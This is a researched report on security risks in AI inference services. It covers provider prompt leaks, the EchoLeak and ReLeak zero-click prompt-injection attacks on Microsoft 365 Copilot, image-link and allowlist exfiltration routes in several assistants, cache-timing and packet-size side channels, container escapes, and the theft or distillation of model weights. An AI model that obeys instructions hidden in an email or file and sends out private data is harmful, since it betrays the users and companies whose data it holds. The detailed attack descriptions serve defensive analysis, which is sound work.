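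It is also hard to know how typical these providers are. Dragos tested services that many people use, including gateways and resellers, while a bank that buys directly from a large American model owner sends its data through fewer companies. But one large American provider kept visiting a secret link for more than two months after a single request to its search service. A search service has to open links, so the first visit means little, but the later ones show that the provider had kept the address.

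OpenRouter's continual testing should eventually show which providers leak repeatedly. It will probably work less well as providers learn to expect it, because a company that stores prompts against its own policy can avoid detection by not opening the links.

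## EchoLeak and the data an assistant can be made to send out

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, meant that an outsider could email an employee and the company's assistant could then leak confidential data while answering one of the employee's questions. The attacker didn't need stolen credentials, which the thieves at Fireworks used, or access to the route prompts travel, which the people Dragos caught reading prompts had.

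Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and the other Office programs. According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, when an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Ravia leads the laboratory that found EchoLeak. The laboratory belonged to Aim Security, which sells protection against such attacks and promotes it in the same post.

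### How a stranger's email could give instructions

Copilot searches with the employee's permissions, so it can find whatever the employee could open, including internal files and email from anyone. The model receives all of this and the question as one text, and has no reliable way to tell which sentences are instructions and which are only material to read. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in text that the model will read and follow. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, compared such a model to "a person that does everything he reads" in an interview for *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025).

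No access check failed. The employee was allowed to read both the stranger's email and the internal files, and the check did not depend on who had written the instruction to use them. Ravia compares the email to a program with few access rights that gets one with more rights to fetch things for it.

The attacker also needed a way to get the data out, since an outsider cannot log in to a company's Copilot. The window that displays Copilot's answers could load images from the web, and the address of an image can contain other information. The browser requests images as soon as an answer appears, so the employee did not have to click on anything. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack.

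Microsoft had anticipated parts of this attack with a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list restricting which sites the page could load images from. The classifier did not recognise the email as an attack, the filter missed some links, and the list included a Microsoft service that could relay data to an outsider.

According to *EchoLeak*, an academic case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the attacker needed an employee who used Copilot at least occasionally and an email that got past the spam filter. Copilot also had to judge the email relevant to a question the employee asked, and Aim's researchers found a way to make that likely.

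### What was at risk, and the repair

According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in the model's context, the text it was working with at that moment. This included the chat so far, the documents and messages Copilot had fetched, and names loaded in advance. The context held less than the whole mailbox, but probably the most important part. If a bank employee asked Copilot to summarise a client's file, that file would be in the context. The model's weights were not at risk, because they are never in the context.

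Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers, and Aim knew of none either. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, also lists the flaw as not exploited. The number identifies the flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft runs the service, so it is in the best position to know, but a customer would have had trouble checking because an attacker could make Copilot omit the email from its answer. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

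Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and then finished the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Gruss thought five months was very long for such a repair, and attributed the delay partly to how new the problem was. As far as Ravia knows, no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented the attack.

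Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began removing certain links and images from incoming outside text, and that it reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. These changes close known attack routes but do not give the model a dependable way to separate instructions from data.

### Why a TEE would not have stopped it

Running all of Copilot inside a TEE would not have prevented the leak. The stranger's email would still have arrived as data for Copilot to search. The software would have decrypted it inside the TEE next to the client's file, because the model has to read both to answer. The answer would have travelled over an encrypted connection to the employee's browser, which would have loaded the image and sent the data out.

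No one reads protected memory in this attack. Attestation would still succeed, because the attack does not change the code, and the approved software releases the file. ZDR would not have helped either, since the attacker needed no stored copy. Flaws in inference software can also expose data inside a TEE, by a different route.

A TEE design can include rules on outgoing traffic, as *Tyche* does, and these would stop the part of the system that runs the model from contacting an outsider directly. But the answer still has to reach the employee's screen, and in EchoLeak the data escaped from there. Any protection from these rules comes from limiting traffic, which a company can also do without a TEE.

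### The same weakness in 2026

On December 3, 2026 the same team, now part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents as a sequel to EchoLeak. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), each began with an unread email that Copilot picked up while answering an ordinary question, and Microsoft's defences against injected instructions stopped none of them. The attacks differed in how they got the data out, and Copilot's newer abilities had given attackers more ways to do this. One again used images. In another, Copilot saved a document containing a link, which a Microsoft background process later opened. The third used Copilot's ability to run code, in an environment that was supposed to have no network access.

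The team reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20. Microsoft fixed the code flaw on September 17 and the other two on November 11 and 15. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) gives the same dates for the fixes. The repairs took between four weeks and almost four months, somewhat faster than in 2025. Cato knows of no customer who lost data.

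Another Copilot flaw, SearchLeak, became public in June 2026. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Varonis could have stolen emails, login codes, meeting details and private files if a victim clicked one link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters against fraudulent links were unlikely to catch it, according to The Next Web. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw critical but scores it only 6.5, partly because the victim had to click. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time it published the advisory, which lists no exploitation.

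Other companies' assistants had similar flaws. The software developer Simon Willison keeps a running collection of them, and four entries from 2026 show how ordinary the exits were:

| Product | Month | What an attacker could get | How it could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman, an email assistant | January | Text from dozens of emails, some financial, legal or medical | A form on a Google site that the program trusted |
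| Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with files | January | Files the agent could see | An upload to the attacker's own account at Anthropic |
| Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent | May | Links for downloading the user's files | Images in messages the agent sent to the user's own inbox |
| Claude's chat assistant | July | The user's name, home city and employer | The choice of web pages the assistant visited |

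PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a malicious Skill (an add-on for the agent) that could send out Outlook mail, SharePoint files and chat history.

The pattern has persisted at Microsoft and elsewhere. These are researchers' findings with no known victims, unlike the breaches at Fireworks and the prompt thefts that Dragos caught. They are also weak evidence of which product is safest, because researchers examine popular products more often and Microsoft publishes catalogue entries for flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to take any action.

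### Defences and what they cost

On the day EchoLeak became public, Willison (2025) argued that this kind of theft becomes possible when an assistant has access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three stops the theft but also takes away something customers want.

Limiting what the assistant may read reduces the amount of data an attack can expose. Every employee's Copilot can read a folder that somebody once opened to the whole company, so a company can start by correcting old permissions, which has little downside. Stricter limits make the assistant less useful, because it cannot summarise client files it cannot open. For agents that write code, Willison, in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, recommends that any keys the agent can reach belong to test accounts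 with strict spending limits, which reduces the harm a stolen key can do.

**Keeping untrusted text away from private data** would address the cause. Reddy and Gujral suggest that an assistant should answer from internal sources by default, use outside messages only when the employee asks for them, and avoid mixing the two in one answer. Under this rule, Copilot could not check in one step whether a client has accepted the bank's latest offer, because the acceptance is in the client's email and the offer is in an internal file. A milder version labels outside text and tells the model not to obey it. This allows the comparison but works only if the model follows that instruction.

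Untrusted text is also hard to identify. In August 2025 the security company Zenity Labs showed that a customer's support request could pass automatically into a company's task list, where a developer's coding agent in Cursor would read it and leak a secret. Cursor advised connecting the agent only to sources of trusted content. Willison doubts that this is practical, since attackers have so many ways to get text into a model's input.

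Classifiers that look for malicious instructions reduce an assistant's usefulness the least, because they leave ordinary email alone. But an attacker can keep trying. If a classifier caught 99% of attacks and each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent 100 different emails would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, but this may favour the attacker, who can reuse a successful wording against every customer of the same product. Willison therefore considers a 99% detection rate a failing grade in security.

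**Blocking the ways out** is generally the easiest of the three, in Willison's view. The main tool is a list of permitted sites, and several of the flaws came from lists that were too broad. EchoLeak and the Superhuman and Claude Cowork attacks all went through addresses that the product allowed. In 2025 Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had expired, and researchers registered it. A permitted site is safe only if no outsider can collect data through it, which rules out many large services where anyone can open an account.

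Fixed rules in the surrounding software protect data better than instructions to the model, because a prompt cannot override them. Anthropic barred Claude's chat assistant from visiting web addresses it had composed, which blocked the most common form of the attack outright. The July flaw came from an exception for links on pages the assistant had already opened. Anthropic removed the exception, so the assistant can no longer follow those links, even when a user wants it to.

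A company can also require the employee's approval before the assistant sends anything. Copilot Cowork did not require approval for messages to the user's own inbox, which looked harmless, and the May flaw used those messages. Requiring approval more often would close such gaps but slow the work the assistant is supposed to speed up, and people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them.

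Reddy and Gujral rate eight defences against the steps of the attack. They expect strict limits on outgoing requests, along with human approval, to stop zero-click theft, and they expect labelling outside text to be insufficient on its own. These ratings are predictions, because they ran no experiments, and they leave open how much less useful a secure combination would make the assistant. The disclosures fit their ranking reasonably well, since Microsoft's classifier failed in both 2025 and 2026. But the limits on outgoing requests also failed wherever they had an exception, and Microsoft had to close the routes for data out of Copilot one by one as the product gained the ability to write files and run code.

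## Leaks between customers who share a service

In 2023 OpenAI temporarily took ChatGPT offline because a bug in a caching system, rather than an attack, had let some users see the titles and histories of other people's chats. Inference providers keep costs down by serving many customers from the same GPUs, and they rely on software to keep each customer's data separate. Users noticed the ChatGPT bug because strangers' chats appeared on their screens, but researchers have since found leaks that a victim would have little chance of noticing.

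### What a shared prompt cache gives away

After a model finishes an answer, a prompt cache keeps the key-value data the model computed from the prompt. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the server loads the stored data for that text and computes only the rest. The match has to start at the first token because the results for each token depend on everything before it. A prompt that starts "Summarise the attached contract for the board" can reuse work done for "Summarise the attached contract for the auditors", but "Please summarise the attached contract" can reuse none of it.

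*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) cites measurements in which caching made GPU inference 1.5 to 10 times faster, and notes that OpenAI took 90% off the price of cached input on its GPT-5 models.

Reuse also makes the answer start sooner, and anyone who sends a prompt can measure the delay. If each customer has a separate cache, customers can learn only about their own prompts this way. If all customers share one cache, a quick start suggests that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. An attacker needs only an ordinary account and a guess at the text. For example, a rival that has obtained a draft merger announcement and wants to know whether a bank is working on the deal could send the draft and see how fast the answer starts. In practice the rival would usually also have to guess the bank's standing instructions, since those tend to come first in the prompt.

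Encrypting the cache, as OpenAI does, does not remove this timing signal, because a cache hit still saves the server the same amount of time. Zero data retention (ZDR) does not always cover cached prompts.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They collected two sets of response times from each provider. One set came from new random prompts, which no cache could contain. For the other set, a "victim" account sent a random prompt, and then an "attacker" account sent a prompt with the same long beginning.

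If a provider does not share a cache between the two accounts, every timed prompt is new to it and the two sets should look alike. Gu and colleagues made this their null hypothesis, the assumption that the data would have to overturn. They compared 250 times from each set with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(t) be the share of answers that start within t seconds. The test takes the largest gap between the two curves:

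D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

A large D means prompts that began like an earlier one got faster answers. The researchers reported caching only if a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred million tests. They ran the test for a single user, then for two users in one organisation, then for users in different organisations.

Researchers found caching at eight providers. Seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate) shared a cache among all customers. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies documented.

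The positive results are strong evidence because the threshold was so strict, but the negative ones are weaker. The timing test found no caching at DeepSeek, which openly caches prompts and reports the number of cached tokens in its responses, so other providers with a clean result may also have been caching. One member of the research team co-founded Together AI, where the audit found no caching, but the team says it tested every provider the same way.

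Gu and colleagues showed that a stranger could check a guess about a long prompt, but they could not recover other people's prompts word by word. One wrong guess ends the match, and each guess is itself cached, which spoils later measurements. The signal also faded towards chance for short prompts. They do not rule out a future attack, particularly on forms where only the personal details are unknown.

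The timing also let the researchers infer the general architecture of OpenAI's embedding model, which the company had not published. Only some model designs can reuse the beginning of a prompt when the ending differs, and the timing indicated that this model did.

The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI closed the leak in its embedding model before the paper appeared.

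### Gateways that pool their customers

When Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks a year later, in November and December 2025, all three kept different accounts' caches separate. Fahey then sent the same kind of test through OpenRouter and found cache sharing at all three.

These providers separate caches by the account that logs in. OpenRouter normally uses its own account for its customers' requests, so the provider treats them all as one organisation. The cache sharing stopped once customers connected their own provider keys to OpenRouter, which suggests that the shared account caused it.

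The amount of sharing varied by provider. Timings gave clear evidence of sharing at Fireworks but were inconclusive at Groq. However, Groq's responses include the number of tokens that came from the cache, so an attacker could detect a match without timing anything. Every response that gave a count showed a match with text another OpenRouter customer had sent. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests showed a match.

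Fahey warns that gateway customers could reconstruct each other's prompts but did not try it, and failed attempts by Gu and colleagues suggest it would be hard. The tests also covered only one model per provider and used random text. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but Fahey heard nothing more after sending an invitation.

### What the size of encrypted messages reveals

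A stranger on the same network can learn something about a conversation without an account at the provider. Chat services usually stream an answer, which means they send each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. TLS hides the content of these messages but not their length:

length of encrypted message = length of original message + a constant

An observer sees the size of each packet and the pauses between packets. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used the sizes to reconstruct parts of answers, and Cloudflare responded by adding random padding to its own AI products.

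In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), both at Microsoft, tested whether the same traces reveal the topic of a question. They had an LLM write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. Then they recorded the encrypted traffic and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering questions. They kept 20 of the 100 versions out of training to test whether the classifiers could recognise the topic in new wordings.

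The researchers scored the classifiers on a scale that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) with recall (the share of conversations on the topic that get flagged). A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% in this test. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Scores were lower for Google's models (82–84%) and Amazon's (71–78%). Google sends many tokens in each message, which probably makes topics harder to detect, but one of the Amazon models sent tokens one at a time, so grouping can't fully explain the lower scores.

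In real traffic, very few conversations are about the topic an observer is looking for. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. They calculated that, for the same 17 models, an observer could identify 5–20% of the target conversations with 100% precision.

This projection is less certain than it sounds because the test set was apparently small. The published figures are consistent with about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total, so 100% precision means the classifier raised no false alarms among them. A true rate of up to about 13 false alarms in 10,000 could produce the same result. At that rate, an observer of 10,001 conversations, one of them the target, would get about 13 false alarms and have at most a one-in-five chance of finding the target. For three OpenAI models, the projected precision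 falls to 10.5% when the classifier must catch half of the target conversations, and a single false alarm in the test set is enough to cause that drop. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading.

The experiment also tested only one topic, with single short questions in controlled conditions. In other ways, it may understate the risk. The classifiers improved with more data, and a long conversation may reveal more than one question does. An observer who follows a particular person also has far fewer conversations to sort through than one who watches a whole network, so false alarms matter less.

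McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had protections in place by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI now adds random text of varying length to its streamed responses, Azure copied the method, and Mistral uses something similar. Some providers declined to make changes, and several never replied.

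Padding lowered the attack's score for GPT-4o mini on Azure from 97.5% to 92.9%. The researchers also simulated two other defences on OpenAI's version of the model. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered the score from 98.2% to 94.8%. Inserting fake messages lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%, but typically increased traffic to two to three times its original volume. The defences were unusually ineffective for this model, and grouping worked much better for most of the others the researchers tried.

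Microsoft no longer considers the remaining risk on Azure a practical threat. That may be right for an attacker scanning a whole network, but Microsoft is assessing its own product, and 92.9% is still a high score in a laboratory test.

Microsoft advises concerned users to avoid sensitive topics on networks they don't trust, use a virtual private network (VPN), or turn streaming off. A bank's application could easily turn streaming off and wait for the complete summary, so an observer would learn little more than the summary's total length and how long it took. A TEE would not help unless the software inside it also disguised the messages, because the observer sees them after they leave the protected machine.

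### Escapes from containers on shared machines

The damage is much greater if one customer can take over the machine that serves the others. Many AI services rely on containers to prevent this. A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a separate view of the computer that hides other containers' files and processes. Containers use few resources and start quickly because they share the host machine's operating system. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, which puts a stronger barrier between customers.

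Wiz, a cloud security company, found that AI providers tend to run different customers' models and training jobs in containers that share a GPU. These containers generally rely on NVIDIA's Container Toolkit for GPU access. The toolkit is a set of programs that sets up each container and runs on the host with high privileges, so a bug in it can let a customer escape their container.

Wiz found such mistakes in 2024 and 2025. Both could give an attacker whose container ran on a vulnerable machine full control of the host. In the 2025 case, a privileged part of the toolkit accepted settings from the container it was preparing. On a service that lets customers run their own containers, the attacker only had to become a customer. Elsewhere, the attacker would have had to trick someone into running a malicious container.

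An attacker on the host could read or alter the data and proprietary models of every other customer on that machine. Wiz also warned that credentials stored on the host could give the attacker access to the provider's control systems, and through them to the data of customers on other machines. Even a bank that only sends prompts to an API has those prompts exposed if the provider processes them on a machine that also runs another customer's container.

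NVIDIA fixed the 2024 flaw within four weeks of Wiz's report. Trend Micro later reported that the repair was incomplete, and NVIDIA issued another update in February 2025. The second Wiz discovery followed that summer, and a further flaw came to light in July 2026:

| Made public | Severity out of 10 | Fixed in toolkit version |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 9.0 | 1.16.2 |
| February 2025 | 8.3 | 1.17.4 |
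| July 2025 | 9.0 | 1.17.8 |
| July 2026 | 8.5 | 1.19.1 |

The UAE Cyber Security Council's alert on the February 2025 flaw and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* on the 2026 flaw describe the same type of error. The toolkit checks something and acts on it a moment later, when it may have changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives the severity of the 2026 flaw.

Operators have to install each update on every machine, sometimes quickly. Wiz published *NVIDIAScape*, its account of the 2025 flaw, with a working demonstration two days after NVIDIA's bulletin. Wiz sells cloud security, so it has an interest in alarming readers, and its posts on the two flaws name no victims. But it had already used similar escapes to reach sensitive customer data at the AI services Replicate and DigitalOcean.

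An attack on NHN Cloud's shared GPU cloud became public on December 6, 2026. NHN Cloud runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. According to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach*, NHN said an attacker had used a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to reach a container. Malicious code later turned up on some hypervisors, and some customers' virtual servers had communicated with outside addresses. TMTPost's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞* dates the first attempt to November 29 and reports that NHN has not confirmed any leak of personal data.

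NHN has not named the driver version or the flaw, so other operators cannot tell whether they have already installed a fix. Malicious code on hypervisors is worrying because the hypervisor keeps virtual machines apart, and Wiz recommends virtual machines as a stronger barrier than containers.

### Separate caches and dedicated machines

Separate caches stop customers from learning about each other through response times. Gu and colleagues expect this separation to keep much of the benefit of caching, since two customers rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. A company can also create separate accounts for departments that should not learn about each other's work. If the bank's deal team had its own organisation account at the provider, other employees could not test guesses about its prompts.

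A provider could instead delay cached answers until they take as long as new ones. Customers would lose the speedup, but the provider would still save GPU time.

As an extra step for gateways, Fahey proposes that the gateway attach a customer identifier to each request and that the provider keep a separate cache for each identifier. OpenAI already accepts a label that influences which cache server handles a request, but requests with different labels can still reach the same server, so this reduces sharing without preventing it. Until gateways and providers agree on something better, customers can connect their own provider keys, though they lose some of the gateway's convenience and price advantage.

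A dedicated machine serves only the bank, so its cache holds no other customer's prompts and it runs no other customer's containers. The bank pays for the GPUs even when they are idle, though, and the machine still depends on the provider's control systems, which an attacker might reach from elsewhere. Message sizes still leak because the traffic crosses the same networks as before.

Wiz recommends a less expensive design that assumes a container will fail and puts at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine, between customers. This works if each customer has a separate program, but it does not help inside an ordinary inference server, where a single program handles everybody's prompts and the GPU computes answers for many customers in one batch.

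### GIFT and the ownership of data on the GPU

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, try to separate customers within that shared program, called a serving framework, which schedules requests and sends computations to the GPU. These frameworks are large and change constantly. vLLM, a popular one, has about 146,000 lines of code and 31 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, and it depends on other software that is many times larger.

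To show the danger, the researchers used a known flaw to take over an old version of vLLM. When two test users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves to the model at the same time, it greeted both as Alice because the GPU had run its normal calculations on the wrong person's data. Ordinary barriers between programs do not prevent this, because the framework is allowed to use both customers' data.

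GIFT treats the framework as untrusted. The customer's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with a key shared only with a small program called the monitor. The framework only schedules work, so it can pass the encrypted tokens along without reading them. The monitor runs in a separate virtual machine and is the only software that can use the GPU. It decrypts the tokens, starts the calculation and records which customer owns each region of GPU memory. It rejects any request from the framework that would mix two customers' data, and it encrypts each answer with the customer's key before returning it.

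Tracking every number in GPU memory would be far too slow, since earlier work that did this made GPU programs 2.5 to 5.7 times slower. One customer's data usually sits together, so Shi and colleagues record one owner for a whole row of numbers. For a batch of 32 requests, each a row of 4,096 numbers, this takes 32 records instead of 131,072. For a simple calculation on that batch, the tracking work falls from 7 × 32 × 4,096 = 917,504 operations to 2 × 32 + 1 = 65.

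The monitor only has to apply ready-made rules for how data moves through 29 families of GPU calculations. It does this on the CPU while the GPU is still busy with earlier work, which hides most of the delay.

GIFT relies on the operating system and the hypervisor being trustworthy, so it does not protect customers from whoever runs the machine. The GIFT-CC variant moves the monitor into a confidential virtual machine and uses a GPU with its own hardware protection. Before sending anything, customers can use attestation to check that this protection is active. The framework stays outside the TEE and still receives only encrypted tokens, so about 3.6 million lines of vLLM and related code stay out of the trusted computing base.

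Shi and colleagues measured the loss of throughput, the amount of work a server completes in a given time, on vLLM and on DistServe, a framework that handles prompts and answers in separate stages:

| System | Largest loss against the unprotected framework | Largest loss against the framework in a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| GIFT on vLLM | 4.1% | Not measured |
| GIFT on DistServe | 2.3% | Not measured |
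| GIFT-CC on vLLM | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| GIFT-CC on DistServe | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| GIFT-CC with speculative decoding | 10.7% | 2.1% |

In speculative decoding, a quick method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them, which requires more traffic between the processor and the GPU. The TEE must encrypt that traffic, which accounts for most of the 10.7%. GIFT-CC adds little overhead compared with a framework that already runs in a TEE. The researchers tested it on only one H100 GPU, which could not fit the largest models they had used with GIFT.

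The tracking rules still need manual work, but only once for each type of calculation. If a company keeps the code of a GPU calculation secret, the rule has to be inferred from samples of its behaviour and may miss something. GIFT-CC also trusts NVIDIA's CUDA software. Shi and colleagues defend this by noting that the software has had no publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in a decade. NHN has not named the driver involved in its breach, so outsiders cannot tell whether the flaw was in software that GIFT-CC would trust.

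GIFT-CC relies on the hardware to stop physical attacks on protected memory, and neither version of GIFT covers side channels. A provider using GIFT would therefore still need a separate cache for each customer, so that customers can't learn about each other from response times, and padding to hide the size of its messages.

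## Copying a proprietary model

There are three ways to copy a proprietary model. A thief can steal the files that hold the weights, whoever runs the machine can read the weights from its memory while the model is running, and a customer can collect the model's answers and train another model to imitate them. The first two give an exact copy, while the third gives only an imitation but requires no break-in. In 2026, this third method became the subject of a dispute between the American and Chinese governments.

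### Theft of the weight files

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, such as running unauthorised code on the owner's machines or using stolen credentials, and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each one. It defines five security levels by what a company at each level can probably stop: amateurs at level 1, professionals looking for an easy target at level 2, criminal syndicates and insiders at level 3, the routine operations of leading state hackers at level 4, and the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5.

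RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) applies the same framework to the know-how behind a model. It notes that an employee can give away a training method in a short conversation. The weights are easier to guard because they sit in one large set of files.

Among the leading laboratories' public statements used here, Anthropic's describes such protection in the most detail. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards that it calls ASL-3. *Activating ASL-3 protections* lists more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must approve any access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved programs. The company also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

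Anthropic aimed these measures at criminals, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state programmes that attack many targets at once. It left out sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state, so the standard corresponds roughly to RAND's level 3. Insiders are a realistic worry. According to *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026), the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

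### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A limit on outgoing traffic works because weights are large and text is small. A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time it takes to leave is

time = size in bits ÷ rate in bits per second

| Limit on outgoing traffic | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
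| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

These rates are examples, not any company's settings. At the fastest rate, a thief could finish before anyone looked at an alarm. At the slowest, the copy would take three months, giving the security team time to notice. Copying time grows in proportion to model size. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, has designed its next model with about 3 trillion parameters, and copying it at 10 megabits per second would take 28 days.

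A low limit on outbound traffic still leaves room for customers' answers. A server that writes 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends 0.32 megabits of text per second. Streaming adds extra data to every message, so a real service would need a higher limit, though still one far below the capacity of a fast network connection.

In 2025, Anthropic described its limits on outbound network traffic as "preliminary." It expected them eventually to make it very difficult to finish stealing a model before being detected, even for an attacker who already controlled much of its network. The limits only slow a theft, so they help only if someone is monitoring the network, and they don't stop a thief from carrying out a copy on a physical disk.

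Limits on outbound bandwidth protect small files poorly. A company that trains an open-weight model further can often store its changes separately, in a file much smaller than the model. An attacker limited to 10 megabits per second can copy a one-gigabyte file in about 13 minutes. Companies that keep such files with a provider therefore depend more on access controls. The attackers at Fireworks stole some unfinished weights.

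### Weights on other people's machines

A model owner can limit outgoing traffic only on a network it controls. When the model runs in a partner's cloud or, like Google's Gemini, on a customer's premises, the machine's operator could copy the weights from memory to its own disk without sending anything over the internet.

This weakness led to a dispute about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the company's safety commitments and promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's weights are only as safe as the cloud companies that host them, and that a determined team inside one of those companies could probably take them.

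The disagreement is partly about whom the promise covers. Anthropic's policy treats a data centre company's staff as outside parties rather than insiders, and requires Anthropic to document separate safeguards for them. The policy does not settle how well those safeguards would work against a partner's own engineers, and people outside the two companies cannot check. A TEE addresses this problem directly, because the owner can release the weights only to machines that have passed attestation.

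### One layer for a few dollars

A model's answers can also contain exact information about its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues were the first to extract such information from commercial language models using only ordinary paid access.

The final layer of a language model turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token the model knows. If W is the layer's weights and g(p) is the list that the earlier layers compute from a prompt p, then

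scores = W · g(p)

A language model's final layer turns an internal list of numbers into a score for each token. The internal list is much shorter than the list of tokens, so the scores follow a pattern that reveals the internal list's length and, with enough data, the layer itself. Some APIs reported part of these scores and let customers adjust them, which allowed customers to find the pattern.

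The researchers recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12 respectively. They obtained a transformed version of the layer's weight matrix, W, because different final layers can produce identical outputs if the rest of the model changes to match. They also found the models' hidden dimensions, the number of values in each internal vector, to be 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI had never confirmed.

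The researchers measured only the length of the list for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. This cost $200 for one and $800 for the other. They estimated that extracting the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000, respectively, but did not extract it, to protect the weights. OpenAI approved the tests beforehand and later confirmed the lengths.

The final layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, a public model the researchers used to check their method, it has 32,000 × 8,192 ≈ 262 million weights, about 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more than this layer and no immediate practical use for it. The length of the internal list (8,192 in LLaMA 65B) was probably the more valuable secret, because it gives a clue to a model's overall size.

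OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested forbidding customers from both seeing and adjusting the scores in one request, because that combination made the attack ten times cheaper. Removing score adjustment would have been simpler, but some customers use it to control a model's wording. Another team found the same weakness at about the same time, which supports the researchers' view that attackers would have found it without their paper.

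Carlini and colleagues left open whether this kind of theft is more dangerous than distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's outputs. The large campaigns that companies and governments have since reported used distillation.

### What distillers collect

A distiller sends a strong model many tasks, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The new model has its own weights, and it improves mainly on the kinds of task the distiller collected. The distiller does not need to know the original's architecture, so hiding it does not prevent distillation.

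The most valuable material for training a student model is the reasoning trace, the steps a model writes before its final answer, because it shows how to reach that answer. Anthropic therefore gives users a summary instead of the raw trace. Several laboratories found ways around this.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic's later *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. Outsiders cannot see the account records behind these attributions, and Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter limits on chip sales to China.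 Lawfare reports, though, that OpenAI and Google also described distillation attacks in February, including one involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories mostly bought it from proxy services. Some of these services used stolen API keys, so distillers are another group of customers for the trade that Google calls LLMjacking.

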